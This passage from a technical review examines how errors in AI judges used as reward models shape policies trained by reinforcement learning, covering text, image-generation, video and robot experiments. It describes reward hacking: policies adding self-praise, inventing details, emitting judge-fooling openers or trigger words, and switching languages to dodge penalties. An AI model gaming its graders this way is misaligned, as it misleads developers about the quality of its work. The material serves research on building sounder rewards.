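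Developers can also deal with known visible cues before passing the picture to the judge. Software can crop plain borders, and a text detector can flag unrequested words. These checks take little compute, but they only cover cues that developers have thought of, and developers need to test each one on good outputs to make sure it doesn't reject them.

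## How a judge's errors become a trained model's behaviour

Two judges with the same error rate can produce very different policies. Errors spread evenly across responses mostly slow learning, but if a judge's errors favour one kind of response, the policy can learn to produce more of that kind.

### The average reward from an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each response, and every accepted response earns 1 point. Its false acceptance rate is a and its false rejection rate is b. If a share p of the policy's responses are correct, the judge accepts a share 1 − b of those and a share a of the rest. The average reward R is therefore:

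R = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The constant a does not depend on how good the policy is, and GRPO cancels it by comparing each response's reward with its group's average. This leaves the factor 1 − a − b, which is how much more reward a correct response gets than a wrong one, on average. The factor is 0.85 when the false acceptance rate a is 10% and the false rejection rate b is 5%, and 0.30 when the rates are 45% and 25%.

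*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models, uses the same formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out how random errors affect training. If the factor is above zero, the policy still learns, but more slowly. If it is zero, the policy stops learning, and if it is below zero, wrong responses come to dominate.

Experiments with text models are broadly consistent with this. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduced the factor to 0.2. The policy's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of the questions had inverted rewards, so the formula is not a guarantee. False acceptances also do more damage than false rejections. In a code-generation experiment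 with the factor fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when false acceptances dominated and 16.0 when false rejections did, compared with 20.8 under a perfect reward.

Slower learning also means that a model learns less by the end of training, because most training runs have a fixed budget. All of these predictions assume that a and b are the same for every kind of response. The tests in the previous two sections give reasons to doubt this, since explanations, detail and printed text all changed how often judges erred.

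### Errors that depend on the response

In the first section, a judge scored four responses 4, 3, 3 and 2, so the two middle ones had advantages of 0. If the judge overrated confident wording, and only the worst response was confidently worded, that response's score could rise to 4. The mean would then be 3.5, the standard deviation 0.5, and the advantages +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training would make the two sound responses that scored 3 less likely, and reinforce the worst response as strongly as the best.

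As in the first section, raising all four scores equally does no damage, but only if the scale has room for the increase. On a scale that ends at 5, a two-point increase makes the scores 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the judge no longer separates the best response from the two middling ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors of both kinds to a reward. They used it to train two text models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program could check the answers, they could track true accuracy while the policy learned from the faulty reward. The accuracies in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's summary, which reports 85.6% accuracy under an error-free reward.

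| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or false rejections, at 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final level |
| Correct answers in a common format rejected | Slower learning |
| Correct answers in English rejected | Long delay, then learning |
| Wrong answers close to the right one accepted | Plateau below the clean level |
| Close answers accepted on one side only, too high or too low | Worse than accepting both sides |
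| Any response containing "Certainly" accepted | Plateau at 64.3% |
| Any response containing "python" accepted | Collapse to 0.6% |

The false rejections did limited damage because the policies found ways around them. When the reward rejected English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different kinds of response. The policy put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working, but when it used "python" it wrote code it could not run and then made up the output. To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues use the conditional advantage of a feature, which is the average advantage of the responses containing it, calculated with the true reward. Suppose two of four responses are right, with true advantages of +1, and two are wrong, with −1. A feature found in both right responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage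 of +0.33, while a feature found in both wrong responses and one right one has −0.33.

Features that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare features with a negative advantage faded during training. Rare features with a positive advantage could still spread, because the policy learned them along with correct behaviour.

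The false acceptance rate before training did not predict the damage. A judge that accepted close answers only above or only below the correct value initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it did more harm, apparently because it pushed the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. A developer who knows from earlier tests that a judge favours some feature can use the labelled outputs to check how common that feature is and whether outputs with it are better or worse than the rest.

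Some of a judge's errors are harmless, and a few help the policy learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified policy with a single prompt. A wrong score did little harm if it was still below the policy's average reward, or if the policy almost never produced the response. An undeservedly low score for a common, mediocre response could speed up learning, because a policy can otherwise stay near such responses for a long time. For example, a VLM that usually writes "a vehicle" might be slow to learn "a red fire engine" if the judge gives the vague caption 3 out of 5, and might learn it faster if the judge wrongly gives that caption a lower score.

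The result about improbable responses covers only a limited stretch of training, and the longer the stretch, the rarer a response must be for the result to apply. It therefore does not necessarily conflict with the arithmetic experiments, in which rare features spread. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that weight a judge's errors by their expected harm. These usually predicted the outcome of training better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

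Policies do not find every weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. They also review an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

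### What an explanation earns

JUPE, a benchmark by Cai and colleagues, measures how an explanation changes a judge's verdict on a fixed answer. It gives mean error rates for 14 judges, which can go directly into the formula.

| Response | False acceptance a | False rejection b | Factor 1 − a − b | Reward if always wrong | Reward if right half the time | Reward if always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
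| Answer only | 0.576 | 0.233 | 0.191 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Answer with chain of thought | 0.714 | 0.117 | 0.169 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

For a policy that is right half the time, the calculation is:

without explanations: 0.576 + 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.672

with explanations: 0.714 + 0.169 × 0.5 = 0.799

Adding explanations raises the average reward by 0.127. Accuracy would have to rise by 0.127 / 0.191, or about 66 percentage points, to produce the same increase, but a policy that is right half the time can gain only 50. A half-right policy that always explains therefore receives a higher reward than one that is always right but never explains. Even a policy that is always wrong receives more with explanations (0.71) than a half-right policy does without them (0.67).

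A correct answer without an explanation scores 0.77 on average, compared with 0.71 for a wrong answer with one. Explanations still add a lot to the total because a policy can easily attach one to every response, while accuracy improves slowly.

The gain ends once every response has an explanation. All responses in a group then get a similar lift, and the comparison within the group cancels most of it. The factor of 0.169 is only a little lower than before, so the policy can still learn to answer correctly. However, the judge accepts every response in more of the groups, which leaves no differences to learn from. With eight responses per group and independent verdicts, this would happen in about 17% of groups, up from 4%. A policy that explains its answers from the start, as many reasoning models do, never gets the gain.

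Such a policy can still earn more reward by making its explanations fit its answers. JUPE includes an extreme mismatch, in which the explanation belongs to a different question. A policy that answers half the questions correctly would earn an average reward of only 0.36 with these explanations, compared with 0.80 with matching ones.

The calculation assumes a plain accept-or-reject reward and a policy whose accuracy stays the same when it explains itself. It also assumes that JUPE's rates, which come from hard questions, apply to the policy's own questions and explanations. On JUPE's easier questions about everyday photos, a plain explanation raised the false acceptance rate from 27.0% to 42.5% and lowered the false rejection rate from 13.7% to 4.0%. The reward again rises by about 0.13, but on these questions an accuracy gain of only 21 points would raise it as much, because the judges were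 much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, adding a chain of thought raises the reward of a half-right policy by 0.23 and lowers the factor from 0.20 to 0.10, which leaves the policy much less to learn from. With Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Luna, adding one lowers the reward by about 0.03, so the policy would have no incentive to add explanations. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy on these verdicts, so the figures describe incentives, not observed behaviour.

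### Habits that policies have learned from judges

Developers have seen policies pick up comparable habits. In early runs of *Vero*, a VLM trained partly on the scores of a text-only judge began to praise its own answers, ending one description with the claim that it "satisfies all requirements". The policy also invented details that nobody could read reliably from a screenshot, such as exact colour codes and a "15px vertical gap" between two fields.

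The developers changed the judge's prompt so that any response containing self-evaluation automatically got the lowest score, and they report that this was enough to stop the hacking. They give examples but not how often the hacking occurred before and after the change. The rule targets self-praise, which a judge can recognise from the text, but a judge without the image still cannot check whether a measurement is real.

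The same project also shows why developers still use judges. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward that only extracts and checks short answers lowered its average score on captioning and instruction-following tests from 64.8 to 34.3. Training it with a set of rewards suited to each task, including the judge for open-ended answers, raised the score to 70.6 instead. The judge was one of ten reward types, so it doesn't explain the whole gain. But a version trained without open-ended tasks and their judge reached only 47.7, even with better formatting instructions.

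Even a mild bias in the reward can shape a trained model's behaviour. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model trained to rewrite search queries for a video platform. The reward came from an existing model that compares queries with videos and slightly favours overlapping keywords. The rewriter learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The reward was also based only on the text of each query up to a length limit, so it did not penalise the queries that exceeded the limit.

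The best-known behaviour that models learn from a judge's errors is writing long outputs. According to *RLAR* (2026), text models trained on a GPT-5 judge's scores wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that some judges of image captions favour long captions and others short ones, and that policies exploit both preferences. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in text-only training, a policy collapsed into writing little more than openers such as "Thought process:", which its judge accepted as correct answers.

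Xing and colleagues replace the caption judge with a test of whether the caption is useful. A text-only model reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and its accuracy is the reward. They keep only questions that a VLM answers correctly with the image and wrongly without it, so the text-only model should need the caption to answer them. In their evaluation of caption quality, a 3-billion-parameter captioner trained this way performed about as well as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

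This reward is still a proxy. It measures only what the questions cover, so an invented detail lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. It suits captions that should be complete, but is less suited to cases where one false statement could endanger the user.

### The July 2026 study of multimodal reward hacking

Most of these cases were discovered by accident. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, published in July 2026, describes experiments designed to produce reward hacking under controlled conditions. In the main task, Safety VQA, the policy receives an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. A smaller set of experiments uses questions about charts. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned on example answers.

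The study compared three main reward designs. R1 uses only the request's risk label and whether the response contains a refusal phrase. R2 adds points for words shared with a reference answer. R3 also rewards responses that are supported by the image. On Safety VQA, a program checks this by comparing the response with a list of things visible in the image. On charts, a VLM judges it. Apart from the chart version of R3, all the rewards in the study are fixed rules, so most of its results provide little direct evidence about VLM judges.

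A reward can favour the wrong behaviour even when every label is correct, as R1 shows. For a dangerous request, R1 gives +3 for refusing and −3 for answering. For a harmless one, it gives +1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing. If a request is dangerous with probability q, refusing scores on average 6q − 3(1 − q) = 9q − 3 points more than answering, so refusing is better rewarded whenever q is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 36% were dangerous, so a policy that could not tell the two kinds apart would score highest by refusing everything. R1 also subtracts 0.01 points per word and gives no credit for correctness, so a good 100-word answer to a harmless request loses 1 of its 1.5 points.

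#### Four measures

The oracle was a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image, the request, the risk label and a reference answer. The study uses the oracle's verdicts in four measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking rate | Share of the trained policy's responses that the oracle labels as hacking |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | The same share, counting only responses that earn more training reward than the starting model's response to the same request |
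| Reward-oracle gap | Average change in the oracle's quality score, from 0 to 10, between the starting model and the trained policy |
| Worse rate | Share of requests on which that score fell |

The names can mislead. The oracle is instructed to count needless refusals and generic answers as hacking, even when the training reward did not cause them. The reward-oracle gap is calculated without the training reward, and a negative value means that quality fell.

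The newly rewarded failure rate is the most useful of the four for finding causes. If it is higher than the overall hacking rate, responses that gained reward are more likely to be bad than responses in general. It was higher for both R1 and R2, at 2 and 32 billion parameters. However, the measure does not require the starting model's response to have been acceptable, so it also counts a bad response that earned more reward by becoming shorter. The study's conclusion that training created new failures therefore goes slightly too far.

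#### Results

The table gives results for requests with clear labels, after training with GRPO.

| Parameters | Hacking rate, R1 | Hacking rate, R2 | Hacking rate, R3 with keywords | Reward-oracle gap, R2 | Worse rate, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
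| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger policies hacked the reward less, but size did not make up for a bad reward. Under R1, the 32-billion-parameter model's quality score fell by 0.64 points on average, and its responses became worse on 54.9% of requests. Under R2, average quality rose at every size, but a developer who looked only at the average would miss that at least a quarter of the responses became worse.

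Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate by 3 to 9 points in the comparisons with R1 and R2 at the two smallest sizes and with R3 at the smallest. The researchers attribute this to the reward design, not to the difficulty of the requests. But they added ambiguous requests to both the training and the test data, so some of the increase may come from a harder test.

They also compared training algorithms, using a deliberately bad reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at the three model sizes tested. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, reached 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a relative of GRPO with different limits on each update, fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward, which may be why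 it did less damage. A realistic judge is far less crude than this reward, so the algorithms might rank differently with one.

#### Keyword checks and VLM checks

The R3 results matter most for VLM judges. The version that checks the response against a list of visible objects raised the hacking rate on Safety VQA by 2.2 to 3.4 points over R2 at every model size. The version that has a VLM check the response lowered the hacking rate on charts from 10.0% to 8.5%.

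A good explanation for the difference is that a policy can satisfy a keyword check by naming objects, as in a refusal that mentions the knives in the picture without engaging with the request. The VLM is instructed to treat such a response as unsupported by the image. The keyword result is fairly convincing because the direction was the same at all four sizes. However, with 320 test requests, an increase of 2.2 points amounts to only about seven responses.

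The evidence for the VLM check is weaker. The comparison changed both the task and the method of checking, though the study describes it as changing only the method. Nobody ran both checks on the same requests. More seriously, Qwen3-VL-235B supplied the VLM check during training and was also the oracle that measured the result. The description of the chart reward contradicts an appendix, which states that the oracle model was never used in training.

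A policy trained on one model's verdicts may learn to produce outputs that the model scores highly, and the same model would then detect less hacking even if nothing else had improved. The two roles used different instructions, and the oracle had a reference answer, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. A fair test would apply both checks to the same task and have people or an unrelated model measure the outcome. The study gives a developer a reason to prefer a VLM check to keyword matching, but without such a test its 1.5-point improvement is not a reliable estimate of the benefit.

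### When a video model stops using the video

Even a reward that grades every answer correctly can also teach a policy to rely less on its visual input. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, June 2026) studied this with Qwen3-VL-8B and questions about videos. The reward gave 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and no judge was involved.

Xu tested whether the policy used the video by shuffling the frames and counting how often its answers to questions outside the training set stayed the same. Early in training, shuffling left 75% to 78% of the answers unchanged. The share rose abruptly between about steps 16 and 24, then settled at 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

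The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Shuffling the frames changes the order of events but leaves each frame intact, so the test can't distinguish a policy that answers from a single clear frame from one that ignores the video. Most answers were already unaffected by shuffling before the jump. The experiment does show that training on correct answers alone made the policy less sensitive to frame order within a few steps.

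Xu then added a penalty, λ, for correct answers that did not change when the frames were shuffled. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

Xu suggests that most of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut, but the penalty itself may have caused some of the 27-point drop. With λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 1 − 1 = 0 points, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. On any question that a single frame can settle, a policy therefore earns more reward by being wrong than by giving the same right answer both times. A policy could also learn to change its answer whenever the frames look shuffled,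 which would be a new form of reward hacking. A safer version would apply the penalty only to questions whose answer depends on the order of events.

The penalty was less effective when it was introduced later. Xu took copies of the unpenalised policy from before, during and after the jump, and trained each for another 50 steps with λ = 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% in the copy from before the jump and to between 74% and 78% in the copy from during it. In the copy from after the jump, it stayed between 78% and 88%. However, a late penalty may only need more time. In a 150-step run with the same penalty from the start, the share first rose to 89% and then fell to 67%, so the habit could be reversed after it had formed. All of these runs used one model and one form of penalty, so the step numbers don't indicate when the change would happen in other setups.

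## Image generators and robots trained on judged rewards

Several research groups have trained image generators and robots on different rewards and compared the results. These comparisons show which of a judge's errors end up in the pictures or the robot's behaviour, and which do little harm.

### One image generator, several rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards. These included HPS, a small scoring model built on CLIP and trained on human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector used to reward pictures that contain the objects in the prompt; and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Of these three, only ORM is a VLM judge. Another run combined HPS and Grounding DINO.

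The researchers tracked eight metrics during training. The policies trained on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily scored higher on their own reward, but their scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The policy trained on HPS improved on HPS and aesthetics but got worse at matching the prompt, and its scores started to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, another preference model, was not used as a reward in any run and did not rise consistently in any of them.

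A falling metric is weak evidence on its own, since the metrics have biases too. HPS gives vivid colours higher scores, so a lower score may only mean a plainer picture. The pictures are stronger evidence. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, and training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. All the runs produced distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

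These examples don't establish that training caused the distortions. A distortion detector that Hong and colleagues built later gave the generator roughly the same scores throughout training, which suggests that the generator already had the fault and the rewards failed to remove it.

### Which rewards notice a distorted object

Hong and colleagues then tested nine rewards on 202 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair had the same prompt, and people had labelled one as free of artifacts (visibly unrealistic distortions) and the other as containing them. A tie counted as half correct.

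| Reward | Type | Prefers the clean picture | Tie | Prefers the distorted picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | Prompted VLM | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | Fine-tuned VLM | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | Preference model | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
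| DeQA | Fine-tuned VLM | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | Model of visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | Image-quality network | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Being a VLM is not enough to make a judge reliable at telling clean pictures from distorted ones, since DeQA did no better than guessing. The accuracies also don't distinguish ties from preferences for the distorted picture. UnifiedReward's main weakness is that it gave both pictures the same score in almost half of the pairs. When its scores differed, it preferred the clean picture 78% of the time, nearly as often as ArtifactReward. In GRPO, equal scores give the policy no reason to avoid distortions, but HPS would reinforce the distorted picture in 94 of the 202 pairs.

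ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own remedy, is also a prompted VLM. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether a picture contains artifacts and takes the probability of "no" as the reward. The prompt came from an automatic search on about 200 labelled pictures. In each round, a language model proposed revisions based on mistakes made with the current prompt, and the software kept the versions that best separated clean pictures from distorted ones. The final prompt names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and instructs the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward's lead over rewards built for other purposes is unsurprising, since the search optimised its prompt to detect artifacts.

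### What ArtifactReward adds to training

The next table gives realism scores on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to rate pictures. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines four rewards, including HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM.

| Training reward | 1B model, alone | 1B model, with ArtifactReward | 7B model, alone | 7B model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
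| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19 points. Aesthetic scores fell in the six runs that included HPS, probably because the colours became less vivid. The improvements were smaller on a second benchmark with two fine-tuned judges.

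The table also shows that, despite the distortions from reward hacking, every reward made the 1-billion-parameter model's pictures more realistic than before training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ORM raised realism, while HPS and Grounding DINO lowered it. Although ORM is a VLM judge that rarely noticed distortions, it was still a better reward than HPS or Grounding DINO by overall WISE score at both sizes (0.370 and 0.485, compared with 0.359 and 0.451 for HPS).

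The main reservation is that these scores came from GPT-4o, which may share some preferences with other VLMs, so they can't replace a blind comparison by people. ArtifactReward also preferred the distorted picture in about one pair in five, and a longer training run could push the policy towards distortions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails to detect.

### Success and progress rewards for robots

When a judge scores a video of a robot, a success reward is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it did not. A progress reward also gives partial credit. On Lee and colleagues' five-point scale, 1 means no relevant change in the final state, 3 means good progress with a major requirement missed, and 5 means every requirement is met.

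In their simulated experiments, predicted progress worked better as a reward than predicted success. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to predict one or the other and trained policies on its predictions in three tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on predicted success learned much more slowly. The true success signal was also binary and worked well, so the slower learning came from prediction errors. An error in a success reward reverses the verdict, but a progress score that is off by one point still carries some useful information.

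The choice of frames and cameras matters too, because the decisive moment may be brief or hidden, but extra views don't always help a judge. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score robots' attempts in generated video. Replacing its detailed rubric with a binary verdict made the evaluation worse. Including the wrist camera when judging success worsened it more, apparently because the generated wrist view contains more visual errors.

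### RoboReward's benchmark

Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so they offer few failures for training or testing a judge. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful videos by changing the task or cutting the video short before the robot finished. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They used these examples, together with recordings of real successes and failures, to train two judges called RoboReward. When the smaller judge was trained without the created failures, its average error on the benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

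The benchmark has 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the label on the five-point scale. The last column covers the 1,000 attempts from RoboArena, where people watched real robots and scored their progress.

| Judge | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
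| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The RoboArena column is probably the fairer test. GPT-5 mini helped to design the altered tasks and checked their labels, and the person who verified each label saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning. This may explain why GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5 on the whole benchmark, although it also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena. RoboReward 8B learned from labels produced by the same process. It improved on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built from, by 0.227 points overall but only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B beat every OpenAI and Google model in the table.

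Accuracy also depends on the robot and the task. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.37 points on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.49 on a set in which a robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them. A developer therefore can't infer a judge's accuracy on a new robot from its overall rank. The error measure also treats overrating and underrating alike, although they can affect training very differently.

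### Training real robots on the verdicts

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. The arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel in one task and pull out a drawer in the other. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
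| Person | 75% | 90% |

The gap between RoboReward and the person on the drawer task is only two attempts, which could be chance with so few trials. The gap between the two judges on the monkey task, ten successes against two, is less likely to be chance. Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically for robotics, yet training on its verdicts achieved almost nothing on that task.

Lee and colleagues give examples of the judge's mistakes. In one video, the gripper slipped to the side of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the judge gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer and the judge gave it a 2. A third video ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel, and the judge gave it a 5.

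They then asked the model to describe each video. It correctly named the objects in all three, but it wrongly described the gripper closing around the handle in the failed drawer attempt and the toy landing on the towel in the monkey attempt. Its description of the successful drawer attempt stopped before the robot grasped the handle. The model seems to fill in how such a scene usually goes and to lose track of what happens near the end. The descriptions contain the same errors as the scores, although descriptions written afterwards are not a reliable record of how the model chose those scores.

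Giving full marks while the toy monkey is still held above the towel is a particularly dangerous mistake for training. A policy that learned to hold the toy there would receive full reward whenever the judge made this error, so it would have no incentive to release the toy.

### Reward that rises while the task stays unsolved

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a policy earned more and more reward without completing its simulated nut-assembly task. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave a verdict at every time step, so one attempt could earn many undeserved rewards.

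The policy may have failed because the judge rewarded unfinished work slightly more often than finished work. On clips from expert demonstrations, the judge accepted 5.3% of those in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. The formula for reward errors from the previous section therefore gives a negative factor, 1 − 0.053 − 0.994 = −0.047.

The remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts. An expert first provides a few demonstrations, only three in the simulated tasks, with labels that mark when the task is complete. Software cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive time steps, which yields many examples of unfinished work without anyone recording a failure. A second VLM sees the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. The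 software keeps the proposal if it improves this objective:

objective = (1 − a) + 0.01 × (1 − b)

Here a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate. The small weight of 0.01 gives priority to avoiding false acceptances. A perfect judge scores 1.01, but a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, so the search can get stuck on such a judge. To reduce this risk, the method runs ten searches of 100 rounds each and picks the best result.

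The table gives the error rates on the demonstration clips. The last column is calculated from them.

| Task | False acceptance, before → after | False rejection, before → after | Factor 1 − a − b, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | 26.1% → 0% | 0% → 31.2% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 99.4% → 85.1% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 100% → 58.7% | 0 → 0.41 |
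| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 93.3% | 0.32 → 0.07 |

The new instructions made useless rewards informative for the nut and the stick. They lowered the factor for the can and the square nut, yet the policies still learned better. This suggests that false acceptances do more harm than their share in the formula implies. It may also mean that clips from expert demonstrations, which contain no dropped nuts or missed grasps, poorly represent the judge's errors on a learning policy's attempts. The zeros in the table also come from the same clips that the search used to choose the instruction.

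In a test where a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with Demo2Reward succeeded about as often as one rewarded based on the gripper's measured position. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

Some of the new instructions are odd. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because it looks red to the judge. Another tells the judge to accept a mug under a coffee machine only if a green dot is visible. Such details can work while the scene looks the same, but a new camera angle or different lighting could make them wrong. The developer should therefore test the final instruction on recordings from the setting where the robot will train, including failed attempts.

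### When most rewarded attempts are failures

When successes are rare, even a judge with low error rates can reward mostly failures, as the first section noted. To see which error rate matters more, suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. It accepts 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so the share of rewarded attempts that succeeded is:

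45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

The table compares this judge with three others on the same 1,000 attempts.

| Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Rewarded successes | Rewarded failures | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 90% | 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% |

Catching every success barely raises the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 2% nearly doubles that share, even if the judge then misses 40% of the successes. The problem shrinks as the robot improves. If the robot succeeds in half of its attempts, 90% of the attempts the original judge accepts are real successes.

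The harm from the undeserved rewards depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the policy can still improve if the errors are random, because a success in this example is nine times as likely to earn a reward as a failure. Methods that imitate every accepted attempt are more vulnerable to these errors, because 68% of the attempts they copy would be failures, though this is still better than the 95% they would copy without filtering.

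### VLAW's stricter threshold

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a judge for this kind of imitation in *VLAW*. They first recorded a robot's attempts at five tasks, such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts, and used the recordings to fine-tune a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The policy then made 500 simulated attempts per task inside this model. A judge based on Qwen3-VL-4B selected the successes, and the policy learned to imitate them along with the real successes.

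Asking the judge for a plain yes or no made it too lenient. The researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand, 22 as successes and 18 as failures. The judge accepted 15 of the successes and 8 of the failures, so it had a false rejection rate of 32% and a false acceptance rate of 44%. With only 18 failures, the actual rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced the number of failed attempts that were accepted. The change requires access to the judge's probabilities but no extra training or queries.

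Two rounds of the whole method raised the average success rate from 46.0% to 86.8%, while imitating only the real successes raised it to 75.2%. The artificial attempts were thus useful despite the judge's errors, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The starting point was also favourable, because the policy already succeeded almost half the time. If a policy succeeded in only 5% of attempts, more than nine in ten of the attempts selected by a judge with the error rates from the 40-attempt check would be failures.

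### Which error costs more

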